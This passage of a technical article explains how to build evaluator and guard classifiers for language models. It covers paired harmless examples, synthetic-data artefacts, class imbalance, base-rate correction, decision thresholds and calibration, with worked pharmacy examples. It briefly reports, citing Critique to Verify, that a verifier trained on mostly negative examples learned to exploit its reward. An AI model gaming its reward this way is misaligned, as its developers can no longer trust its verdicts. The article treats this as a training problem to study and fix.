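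The company then paired every harmful subcategory with a benign mirror that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the intent. For a request for help with arson, the mirror might be a question about how investigators recognize a deliberate fire. The company permitted nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. The mirrors refer to real statutes, cases or events, and a search-based check corrected about 3% of these references.

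A model writes each harmful request and its harmless counterpart in one call, using a real prompt as a style guide, so both have a similar length and tone. Any later change of format or framing applies to both prompts. Automatic checks then look for labels that don't fit the text, prompts that are meant to be harmless but contain usable instructions, and refusals to write the prompt.

The finished dataset has 1,259,451 prompts:

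| Group | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% | Shows what to block |
| Harmless, near the boundary | 47.9% | Prevents false alarms on sensitive topics |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% | Prevents false alarms on everyday prompts |

Nearly half the data is therefore close to a boundary but harmless. (How the ratio between classes affects the evaluator's scores is a separate matter.)

The company at first translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the model learned a shortcut, treating non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather as harmful with near certainty. Translating both the harmful and the safe prompt in each pair reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The report attributes this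 to thin coverage of those languages, whose share of harmful examples was in fact lower than that of English.

On seven mostly English benchmarks, the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9. The best of the other open guard models in the comparison had 87.0 and was about nine times larger. This is a good result for the dataset as a whole, but the report has no experiment that removes only the pairs, so their contribution is unknown. The model's two largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The company had used the training portions of both as style guides or difficult examples, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with their style. The report is also inconsistent in places, giving the larger model's false positive rate as both 3.5% and 4.7%.

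Somewhat more direct evidence comes from images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that makes one unsafe. When training examples were scarce, adding the safe versions to the training data of small image classifiers improved their results on new images. Some of the gain could have come simply from having more images.

### How harmless examples improve detection

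Harmless examples reduce false alarms. They can also help an evaluator catch more positives, because they affect where the threshold can be set.

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy evaluator accepts 10 false alarms per 1,000 supported answers. Of those 1,000 answers, 50 correctly repeat weekend hours from leaflets that list them. An evaluator that has seen weekends only in unsupported answers scores these 50 answers between 0.8 and 0.9. To stay within the limit, the developer has to set the threshold close to 0.9, so an unsupported answer that scores 0.85 gets through. The developer then adds supported answers about weekends to the training data, but no unsupported ones, and the retrained evaluator scores the 50 answers around 0.2. The threshold can now drop to 0.5, and the evaluator catches the same unsupported answer.

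Sharma and colleagues tested how harmless training data affects their chemical-weapons evaluators. They had generated training texts from a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines. They then retrained the evaluators without the harmless-topic texts, keeping a fixed pool of other benign texts. Including the harmless-topic texts improved robustness, meaning resistance to attempts to extract harmful information, by over 40%. The researchers attribute this to the texts helping the evaluator recognize the kind of harmless query used to set the threshold.

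Another possible reason is that the evaluator learned to recognize the generated texts, just as in the pharmacy example. Without the harmless list, all the texts generated from the lists were harmful, while the benign texts came from a separate pool. A follow-up experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues divided the harmless list into harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, which this evaluator was supposed to let through. Leaving out any one group made the evaluators worse, even though the other two still supplied generated harmless texts.

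The group of harmful topics outside chemistry is easy to forget. Martin and Roger trained a model to flag cyberattacks and found that it also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Negative examples that are bad in some other way teach an evaluator what its criterion doesn't cover. For the pharmacy evaluator, these examples would include rude, badly written or unhelpful answers whose claims are all supported.

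Neither experiment by Sharma and colleagues isolates the effect of near misses. Removing the topics far from chemistry also hurt performance, so the results support broad coverage of harmless texts at least as much as they support using pairs.

### Artefacts of synthetic text

Generated examples often differ from real texts. They can be too tidy, too explicit or too similar in length. Sometimes the generator refuses to write a bad example, and the refusal goes into the dataset under the intended label. If refusals occur mostly in one class, they become another shortcut for the evaluator. Astroware AI found a Swahili refusal in its data that a filter for English phrases had missed.

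*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to guard against such features, developed at the software company Softplan for models that route court communications to the right office. A program first samples a specification, with items such as the type of legal act, the deadline and whether a court has granted an injunction. It then applies fixed rules to turn the specification into labels, and finally builds the text from a stock of templates and phrases. For the pharmacy evaluator, the program might set the leaflet's opening days to Monday to Friday and the answer's to every day, and the rules would then label the answer "unsupported".

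The text may still contradict the labels or give them away, so Antunes and colleagues test the data before using it:

- They train a simple classifier on surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, and require that it predict the labels no better than it would if they were shuffled at random. They also plant a shortcut on purpose to check that the test can find one.
- Some features are allowed to predict a label because they are part of its meaning. For those, they check that the text, and not just the accompanying metadata, separates the examples that share the feature.
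- A classifier has to recognize the intended legal act in every template kept aside for evaluation. If a template reads like a different act, they rewrite it.
- Each piece of evidence, such as a granted injunction, has many possible wordings, and no single word always signals the opposite label.

They also keep the phrases used for training apart from those used for testing.

These checks would flag the pharmacy dataset in which people wrote one class and a model wrote the other, if the surface features included word counts. They can't find mistakes in the rules themselves. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a communication that should be labelled as not the institution's business. If the program changes only the subject and leaves the institution as a party to the lawsuit, the text contradicts its label, because any lawsuit against the institution is its business. Antunes and colleagues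 also acknowledge that the checks can't establish that the texts are realistic.

A developer who has only synthetic data may not notice that it is unrealistic. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers trained on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed ones. These classifiers fail on real images, but choosing between models by their synthetic results alone would not reveal the failure. They were deliberately built to fail this way. In the paper's ordinary experiments, errors on synthetic and real images tended to rise and fall together.

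Evaluators trained on artificial errors can work on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) used one model to insert false statements into scientific peer reviews and trained detectors on the result. When other models inserted the errors, F1 generally changed by no more than 0.05, so the detectors weren't relying much on patterns specific to one model. But all the models followed the same procedure, so the detectors could still have learned to spot traces of it. In a set of 1,161 real reviews, people found 20 genuine errors. The best detector caught all of them, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms.

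## Class balance, base rates and the decision threshold

An evaluator learns from the ratio of labels in its training data as well as from the texts. If 98% of the training answers are negatives, an evaluator that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Scoring every answer 0.02 instead of 0.5 also lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.10, so the evaluator can get six-sevenths of the way to zero loss without using the texts. When the classes are equal in size, 0.5 is the best constant score, and any improvement has to come from the texts.

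*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a 2002 method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. On the mammography data that motivated the method, a decision tree was about 97% accurate, but always choosing the common class would have been 97.68% accurate. Language models can have the same problem. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on database records with few positives usually had very high accuracy but a low AUROC, meaning they were poor at ranking positives above negatives. The paper's remedy was focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, so the many easy negatives no longer dominate the total.

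An evaluator can lower its loss by giving every input the most common verdict, but a generator can't do so by giving every question the same answer. For a generator, a balanced dataset is one that covers enough topics and styles. A generator trained on few questions about prescriptions, for example, will answer them less well.

### Precision when positives are rare

The ratio matters again when the evaluator is in use. On the test of 200 answers, half of them positives, the unsupported-claim evaluator had a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 94.7%. Suppose it now checks 10,000 answers with a base rate of 2%:

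| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (unsupported claim) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Negatives (all claims supported) | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged answers are positives, so precision has fallen to 27%. It fell because there are now 49 negatives for every positive; the evaluator tells the classes apart as well as before. Its accuracy is 94.9%, while an evaluator that never flags anything would score 98%.

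For a base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F, the precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table shows the precision at a recall of 90%:

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 64.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 31.1% |

When positives are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 2%, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 27%. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 29%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would lift it to 65%. The *HalluPeer* detector made 20 correct flags and about 250 false alarms, so about one flag in 14 was correct. With equal numbers of good and bad reviews, the same error rates would have made 82% of its flags correct.

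### Correcting scores for a new base rate

An evaluator's scores depend on the base rate as well. Bayes' rule, written in odds, separates the two things that go into a score s:

s / (1 − s) = π / (1 − π) × P(text | positive) / P(text | negative)

The first factor on the right is the odds of a positive before reading the text, and an evaluator learns it from the training data. The second is the evidence in the text. If only the base rate changes, from π to π′, the evidence stays the same. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other gives the corrected score s′:

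logit(s′) = logit(s) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

Here logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by its new share of the examples divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one.

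Suppose the developer trained the evaluator on equal numbers of bad and good answers, and uses it where 2% of answers are bad. A score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. Correcting for the new base rate means adding the logit of 2%, which is −3.89, and subtracting the logit of 50%, which is 0. The corrected logit is −1.69, so the probability that the answer is bad is about 0.155.

| Score after balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 2% |
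|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

The correction shifts every logit by the same amount, so the ranking of the texts and the AUROC don't change. For a program that uses only the verdicts, the correction has the same effect as moving the threshold, here from 0.50 to 0.98.

If the developer doesn't know the future base rate at training time, Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal classes and correct the scores later. Saerens and colleagues describe a way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled texts. Their method starts with the training rate as its estimate, corrects all the scores using that estimate, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

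They tested this with a small neural network trained on artificial data with equal classes. When the first class made up 10% of the test cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Using that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. When the test classes were also equal, the method changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. However, they tested no share below 10%, and an overestimate of almost five points would more than triple a base rate of 2%.

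When positives are rare, labeling a random sample of real texts is safer, but the sample has to be large. In 500 answers at a base rate of 2%, the developer would find about ten positives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Across that range, the corrected value of a 0.90 score could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.25.

### When the texts within a class change

The correction assumes that only the ratio of positives to negatives differs from training, and that the text within each class is of the same kind as before. According to Saerens and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that the training examples were chosen by label alone.

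This correction can fail. Suppose, for example, that 18% of the positives and 2% of the negatives in the balanced training data have scores near 0.90, which is the nine-to-one ratio that a score of 0.90 implies. Among 10,000 answers at a base rate of 2%, the same percentages give 36 positives and 196 negatives, and 36 out of 232 is 15.5%, as the formula predicts. But suppose the pharmacy then starts to open at weekends, and many correct answers now mention Saturday hours. If this raises the share of negatives with scores near 0.90 from 2% to 6%, there are 588 of them, and the true probability is 36 out of 624, or 5.8%, while the correction still gives 15.5%.

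The error can also go the other way. Training data full of near misses has more difficult negatives than real traffic, so the corrected scores of borderline answers tend to be too low. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction doesn't work for classifiers trained with SMOTE, because the artificial examples change the make-up of the rare class itself.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes an extension that treats each class as a mixture of subclasses whose shares can change. For example, supported answers about weekdays and about weekends would be two subclasses of the negatives. The method re-estimates the shares from unlabelled texts, but it still assumes that the texts within each subclass stay the same. A developer with enough labels from real use can avoid this assumption by fitting the probabilities to those labels.

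### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally costly. When they aren't, the developer can work out the threshold from the costs. Suppose a person checks every flagged answer before it goes out, which costs 1 unit, and an unsupported answer that reaches a customer costs 20:

| | Unsupported answer | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 1 |
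| Not flagged | 20 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the answer is unsupported, flagging it costs 1 and letting it through costs 20p on average. The evaluator should therefore flag every answer with p of at least 0.05. Elkan gives the general formula:

t = (c_FP − c_TN) / ((c_FP − c_TN) + (c_FN − c_TP))

The four costs here are 1 for a false positive, 0 for a true negative, 20 for a false negative and 1 for a true positive. The probability must be corrected for the actual base rate. A corrected probability of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of 0.72 on the scores from balanced training. The answer that scored 0.90 is well above this threshold, so a person should check it even though it is probably fine.

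A precision of 27% is acceptable here because a check costs much less than a miss. With 670 checks and 20 missed bad answers, the evaluator's total cost is 670 + 20 × 20 = 1,070 units. Checking nothing would cost 4,000 units, because all 200 bad answers would be missed, and checking everything would cost 10,000.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. In the cost table for a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether the customer is good or bad, so the two entries should be equal. For the same reason, both entries in the "flagged" row above are 1. Entering 0 for a correctly flagged answer would leave out the cost of the check.

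Many developers can't quantify the harm of a miss but know how many false alarms their users will tolerate. They can instead fix the false positive rate by scoring a set of held-out negatives and setting the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. With a 1% limit and 1,000 negatives, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. This method works without probabilities or a base rate, as long as the scores rank answers usefully and the held-out negatives resemble those in use. Estimating the rate precisely takes many negatives. Ten false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 50 to 180 false alarms per 10,000 negatives.

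Similarly, if staff can check only 300 of every 10,000 answers, the program passes them the 300 with the highest scores.

### Ways to train on a rare class

Suppose now that the developer has labelled 10,000 real answers for training and found 200 positives. There are five common options:

| Method | What it does with 200 positives and 9,800 negatives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Keeps the positives and 200 random negatives | Discards 9,600 labelled answers |
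| Oversampling | Uses each positive 49 times | The evaluator may memorize the positives |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on each positive by 49 | A wrongly labelled positive also counts 49 times |
| Synthetic examples | Adds 9,600 artificial positives | They may be repetitive, mislabelled or easy to recognize |
| Data left alone | Moves the threshold after training | Many training batches contain no positives |

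SMOTE works on tables of numbers, where the midpoint between two patients' measurements could describe a real patient. Two written answers have no obvious midpoint, so developers usually have a language model write the extra examples. According to *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), this helps only if the new texts are varied, don't repeat each other and fit their intended label.

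Class weights needn't cancel the imbalance completely. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which the most common class was 225 times as large as the rarest. To avoid extreme weights, it gave a class with n examples a weight proportional to

(1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

with β = 0.9995. For the pharmacy data, this formula would give a positive about 10 times the weight of a negative instead of 49 times. The best weight also depends on more than the ratio. In experiments on retraining the last layer of image classifiers, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that it changed with the number of training examples.

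Liu compared four of these remedies with untreated data, using two kinds of decision-tree model on five public datasets in which the common class was 1.9 to 70 times as large as the rare one. The calibration gap is the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

| Training data | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.850 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.058 |
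| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.061 |
| Oversampling | 0.863 | 0.064 |
| Undersampling | 0.839 | 0.186 |

Undersampling did the most damage on the dataset with the 70-to-1 ratio, where it left only about 50 training examples and raised the calibration gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this more to the tiny training set than to the changed ratio. The control experiment can't separate the two causes, because its random sample was just as small and also balanced. Balanced training should inflate the probabilities in any case, which is what the base-rate correction is meant to undo.

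### What rebalancing adds to a moved threshold

In theory, class weights do nothing that a shift of the threshold can't do. Take a group of texts that the evaluator can't tell apart, of which a share p are positives. If each positive has weight w in the loss, the score with the lowest loss satisfies

logit(s) = logit(p) + log w

A weight of 49 therefore adds 3.89 to every logit and leaves the order of the texts unchanged. Undersampling and oversampling have the same effect on average. Elkan showed that multiplying the number of negatives by t / (1 − t) makes a threshold of 0.5 behave like a threshold of t. For the pharmacy's threshold of 0.05, the developer would keep 516 of the 9,800 negatives. Moving the threshold gives the same decisions in theory and keeps all the data, so Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and making decisions from the probabilities.

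Elkan's evidence came from the simple Bayesian classifiers and decision trees of 2001, but later comparisons mostly agree with it. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Compared with the original data, oversampling lowered the AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. All three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Liu found small gains in AUROC, but on fewer and smaller datasets. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues reviewed, new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the comparisons with a winner, but the variants' inventors ran those tests themselves. Independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong models and well-chosen thresholds.

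All of this evidence comes from tables of numbers, and Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to such data. The theoretical argument also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, but a language model trains on small batches for a limited number of steps. At a base rate of 2%, 52% of random batches of 32 contain no positives, so rebalancing could make training steadier even if it doesn't change the ideal result.

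Oversampling can also make a model much less accurate. In *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), a test of small language models on data from phones and wearable devices, it cut one model's accuracy on one task from 63.2% to 0.7% and another's from 49.1% to 4.4%. *HealthSLM-Bench* attributes the drops to repeated examples amplifying noise in the rare classes, but 0.7% is so far below chance that something else probably failed too.

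Reinforcement learning gives a stronger reason to balance the data. If 75% of the examples have the same label, an evaluator that always gives that verdict earns the reward three times out of four. Once all its judgments of a text agree, it learns nothing from that text, so it can keep giving the same verdict. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a verifier trained on about 75% negative examples learned to exploit its reward, and that sampling equal numbers of both classes solved the problem. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also reports balancing the classes, to keep the model from relying on label frequencies instead of reasoning. Moving the threshold after training is less useful for such evaluators, because reasoning pushes most of their scores close to 0 or 1.

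The main reason to balance the classes, however, is that an evaluator needs enough different examples of the rare class. Intharah and colleagues list a shortage of such examples, overlapping classes and noisy labels as difficulties separate from the class ratio. If a developer can afford to label 1,000 answers and picks them at random, only about 20 will be positives. Including each positive 49 times produces 980 entries but still only 20 different mistakes, perhaps none of them about prescriptions, and changing the decision threshold can't make up for the missing examples either.

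Changing the class ratio after labelling adds no information, but looking for likely positives before labelling, for example by sampling answers from a weaker generator, might yield several hundred positives from the same 1,000 labels. The developer can then correct the scores for the real base rate, although positives found this way may differ from typical ones.

Anyone who resamples should set aside the test data first. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. Oversampling before the split puts copies of the same positive example in both the training and test data, so memorization raises the evaluator's test score.

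### Measurements on trained and prompted judges

Developers of trained judges often report that an uneven mix of labels caused bias, but few have measured how much balancing helps. An early version of the judge in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) was trained on data in which about 56% of the scores were 4. On a test of Chinese chat answers, its scores were off by 1.07 points on average, compared with 0.87 for its teacher, GPT-4. The paper attributes the larger error to the score distribution, but a student can fall short of its teacher for many other reasons.

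Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, rebalanced their data heavily. Their verifier reads one paragraph of an answer and a list of facts that a good answer should contain, and labels each fact "support", "partially support" or "not support". Any one paragraph omits most of the facts, so 84.7% of the labels were originally "not support". For each paragraph, they built new lists of one to ten facts in every possible mix of the three labels. They then removed some "not support" facts from long lists that had too many, and kept a random tenth of the results.

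| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| Partially support | 5.5% | 22.6% |
| Not support | 84.7% | 49.3% |

Fine-tuning on this data raised the average F1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.58 to 0.70, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.72. Ma and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the original mix, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rebalancing. They seem to have rebalanced the validation data as well. If so, precision for "support" would probably be lower in real use than they measured.

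The correction can be large enough to change the most likely label. Suppose a model trained on the new mix gives a fact probabilities of 40% for "support", 30% for "partially support" and 30% for "not support". Applying the formula for several classes to recover the original mix gives 19%, 10% and 71%, so the most likely label changes from "support" to "not support".

*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes judges that check the output of a recommendation system on the shopping platform Taobao. The human labels were so imbalanced that the judges neglected the rare verdicts, a problem the team calls "Majority Class Bias". The team added rare examples from earlier rounds of labelling and cut back the common ones, keeping mostly the newest. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on the rare classes, but give no figures. The published comparison is between untrained and fine-tuned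 judges, whose accuracy on explanations of recommendations, for example, was 56.8% and 89.8% respectively. That difference measures the effect of the whole training, including the rebalancing. Even a comparison from before and after the rebalancing wouldn't isolate the effect of balance, because the age of the examples changed too.

In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of class balance. They fine-tuned several GPT and Mistral models to classify app updates and product reviews by how innovative they were. For each task, they trained on 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples and on the full set, both with balanced classes and with the real-world class shares. In both tasks, models trained on balanced classes improved more smoothly as the data grew and reached a higher best score. On app updates with the real-world shares, fine-tuned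 Mistral models did worse than the same models without fine-tuning until they had all 2,000 examples. With balanced classes, the smaller Mistral model overtook its version without fine-tuning at 1,000 examples.

This separates the effect of class balance from that of the amount of data, but not from that of a change in threshold. Nowak and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. A model trained on real-world class proportions predicts rare classes less often at its default threshold, so it scores lower on macro-F1 even if it ranks the texts equally well. They didn't test whether adjusting that model's threshold would close the gap.

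The mix of labels can also affect a judge without any training. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama judge four worked examples and varied how many of them ended in "yes", meaning that the answer was acceptable. The judge then checked the same 200 answers to questions about videos from each of two benchmarks, so differences between the answers can't explain the results. The table compares its acceptance rate with that of human annotators, in percentage points:

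| "Yes" examples out of four | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 (first set) | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 (second set) | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | +29.5 | +19.5 |

Putting three "yes" examples in the prompt made the judge far too lenient, but three "no" examples didn't make it stricter. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. The design isolates the effect of the examples, but not quite the effect of their labels, because the only set with three "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. The labels are still the likelier cause, because with a single example in the prompt, "yes" again led to more acceptances than "no", by 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

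Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes" and that the "no" examples only cancelled this lean. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted about as often as people did, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The researchers didn't record the scores that could test it. They also didn't try four "no" examples, so a stronger skew might still make the judge stricter.

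## Turning scores into trustworthy probabilities

People who use a generator rarely see its token probabilities and judge only the finished sentence. A low probability for "nine" may only mean that the model was about to write "9 am". An evaluator's score, by contrast, determines whether a program flags a text and whether a person checks it. If the evaluator supplies the reward for training a generator, the score also determines how much each update changes the generator. A threshold such as 0.05, chosen by weighing false alarms against missed positives, is right only if about 5% of the texts with that score are positives.

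### Why hard labels make evaluators overconfident

A hard label is 0 or 1, even when the text is debatable. Suppose annotators would flag 70% of a group of similar answers, so the right score is 0.7. The training set usually contains each answer once, with one label, and a large network can tell the answers apart by incidental details of wording. The network can then lower the loss by scoring the flagged answers near 1 and the others near 0. New answers of the same kind then also get extreme scores, many of them wrong.

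Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one has the same effect, even with unlimited data. On this group, an evaluator that answers "unsupported" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers "unsupported" gets 0.70. Because the reward is highest at complete certainty, Antunes and colleagues expect this kind of training to produce overconfident models. They train instead with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a model that states the true probability. Cross-entropy is one such rule.

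### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with outcomes in groups. A program sorts the texts into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share of positives in bin b|

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the mean of (s − y)², with s the score and y the label. Here are ten answers from the unsupported-claim evaluator:

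| Answer | Label | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.8464 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8464 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.0049 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.95 but 80% positives, and the lower bin has a mean score of 0.05 but 20% positives. The mean score and the share of positives differ by 0.15 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.171, and nearly all of it comes from answers 5 and 6.

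Suppose an evaluator gives every answer a score of 0.5, the base rate in this set. Its ECE is 0 because half the answers are positives, but it can't distinguish positives from negatives. The overconfident evaluator correctly orders 24 of the 25 positive-negative pairs. The Brier score reflects this difference, since the constant guess gets 0.25. A constant guess at a base rate π has a Brier score of π(1 − π). At a base rate of 2% that is 0.0196, which looks excellent, so Brier scores are comparable only between evaluators tested on the same texts.

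### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T:

s′ = sigmoid(logit(s) / T)

A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. On the ten answers, this lowers the two-bin ECE from 0.15 to 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.171 to 0.143. With the common choice of ten equal-width bins, the ECE of the same rescaled scores would be 0.20, because each occupied bin holds only two or three answers. An ECE from a small test is therefore not very informative, and the Brier score is safer because it needs no bins.

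The Platt fit has two parameters:

r = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the evaluator's score and r is the corrected probability. Temperature scaling is the case with a = 1/T and b = 0, and the base-rate correction is the case with a = 1. The developer chooses a and b to minimize cross-entropy on labelled texts that the evaluator was not trained on. If a is positive, the correction keeps the texts in the same order.

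The fit can go wrong when the labelled set is small or easy. If every verdict in it is right, the best T is close to zero, which would turn every score into near certainty. Antunes and colleagues put a limit on T for this reason. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate temperature for the hosted model Jev on each of three benchmarks. On new examples, cross-entropy improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval, a test for invented content. It got worse on RewardBench, where they fitted T on 64 pairs, and on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs with objectively correct answers, where they used 32.

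A calibration fit may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or an AI agent's log. Without a calibration step, the model's average ECE on three benchmarks with new log formats or new policies was 0.30. Temperature scaling on data like the training set reduced this only to 0.18, while adding a calibration term to the training loss reduced it to 0.08. The term compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives the right label on the other versions, and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

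### Averaging over option orders

Some errors in a score come from the layout of the question. A pairwise judge may favour whichever answer it sees first, for example. Running it in both orders and averaging the probabilities for the same answer removes much of this effect:

p̄(A) = ½ × [P(A better, A shown first) + P(A better, B shown first)]

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.70. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared this average with a single run for four prompted judges on three benchmarks. Averaging lowered the expected calibration error for every judge on every benchmark. The largest drop was for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge on RewardBench, from 0.210 to 0.104, and its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.7%. The same method works for a pass/fail evaluator that reads a list of options, with "supported"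 listed first in one run and "unsupported" first in the other.

How much averaging helps depends on the judge. Li and colleagues found that reversing the order changed Jev's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence had been 0.9 or more on only three of them. Averaging did not make Jev's confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, confidence had been that high on about half of the changed verdicts, and averaging raised the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.817 to 0.905.

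Averaging the scores from both orders doubles the number of runs. It also pulls scores towards the middle when the two orders give different results, so the Platt fit should come after averaging. Antunes and colleagues avoid the second run by designing the network so that all options share the same position and can't attend to each other, which makes the result independent of their order.

### Calibration while a generator trains

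In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether an evaluator built by their employer, FuturixAI, stays calibrated while it supplies the reward for training a generator. The evaluator is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with a trained output head. Without seeing the reference answer, it estimates the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. For comparison, they read the next-token probabilities of the option letters from the same backbone without that training.

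Both evaluators averaged their scores over two option orders, and Platt scaling was fitted to each using the same 1,024 labelled solutions, written by four other models. For the company's evaluator, the fitted slope was 1.04 and the intercept was −0.56, so the scaling mostly shifted scores down. For the comparison judge, the slope was 0.72 and the intercept was −0.80, so the scaling also compressed the scores. A raw score of 0.90 became 0.85 for the company's evaluator and 0.69 for the comparison judge.

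They then froze the fits and used each evaluator to train a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. On the 25,600 solutions that the generator wrote during training, ECE was 0.074 for the company's evaluator and 0.141 for the comparison judge. Both evaluators' scores were too low on average. The two sets of solutions differed because the generators diverged during training, but both sets came from the same problems and the same starting model.

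Better calibration did not clearly produce a better generator. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's evaluator and to 75.5% with the comparison judge, a difference within the noise of single runs. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%. (Whether a generator learns to exploit such a reward is a separate matter.)

In the offline tests, about 100 labels were enough for the fit, although the training run used ten times as many. The labels have to come from the kind of text being scored. The fit from mathematics had an ECE of 0.142 on programming answers, and refitting on 100 labelled programming answers lowered it to 0.090.

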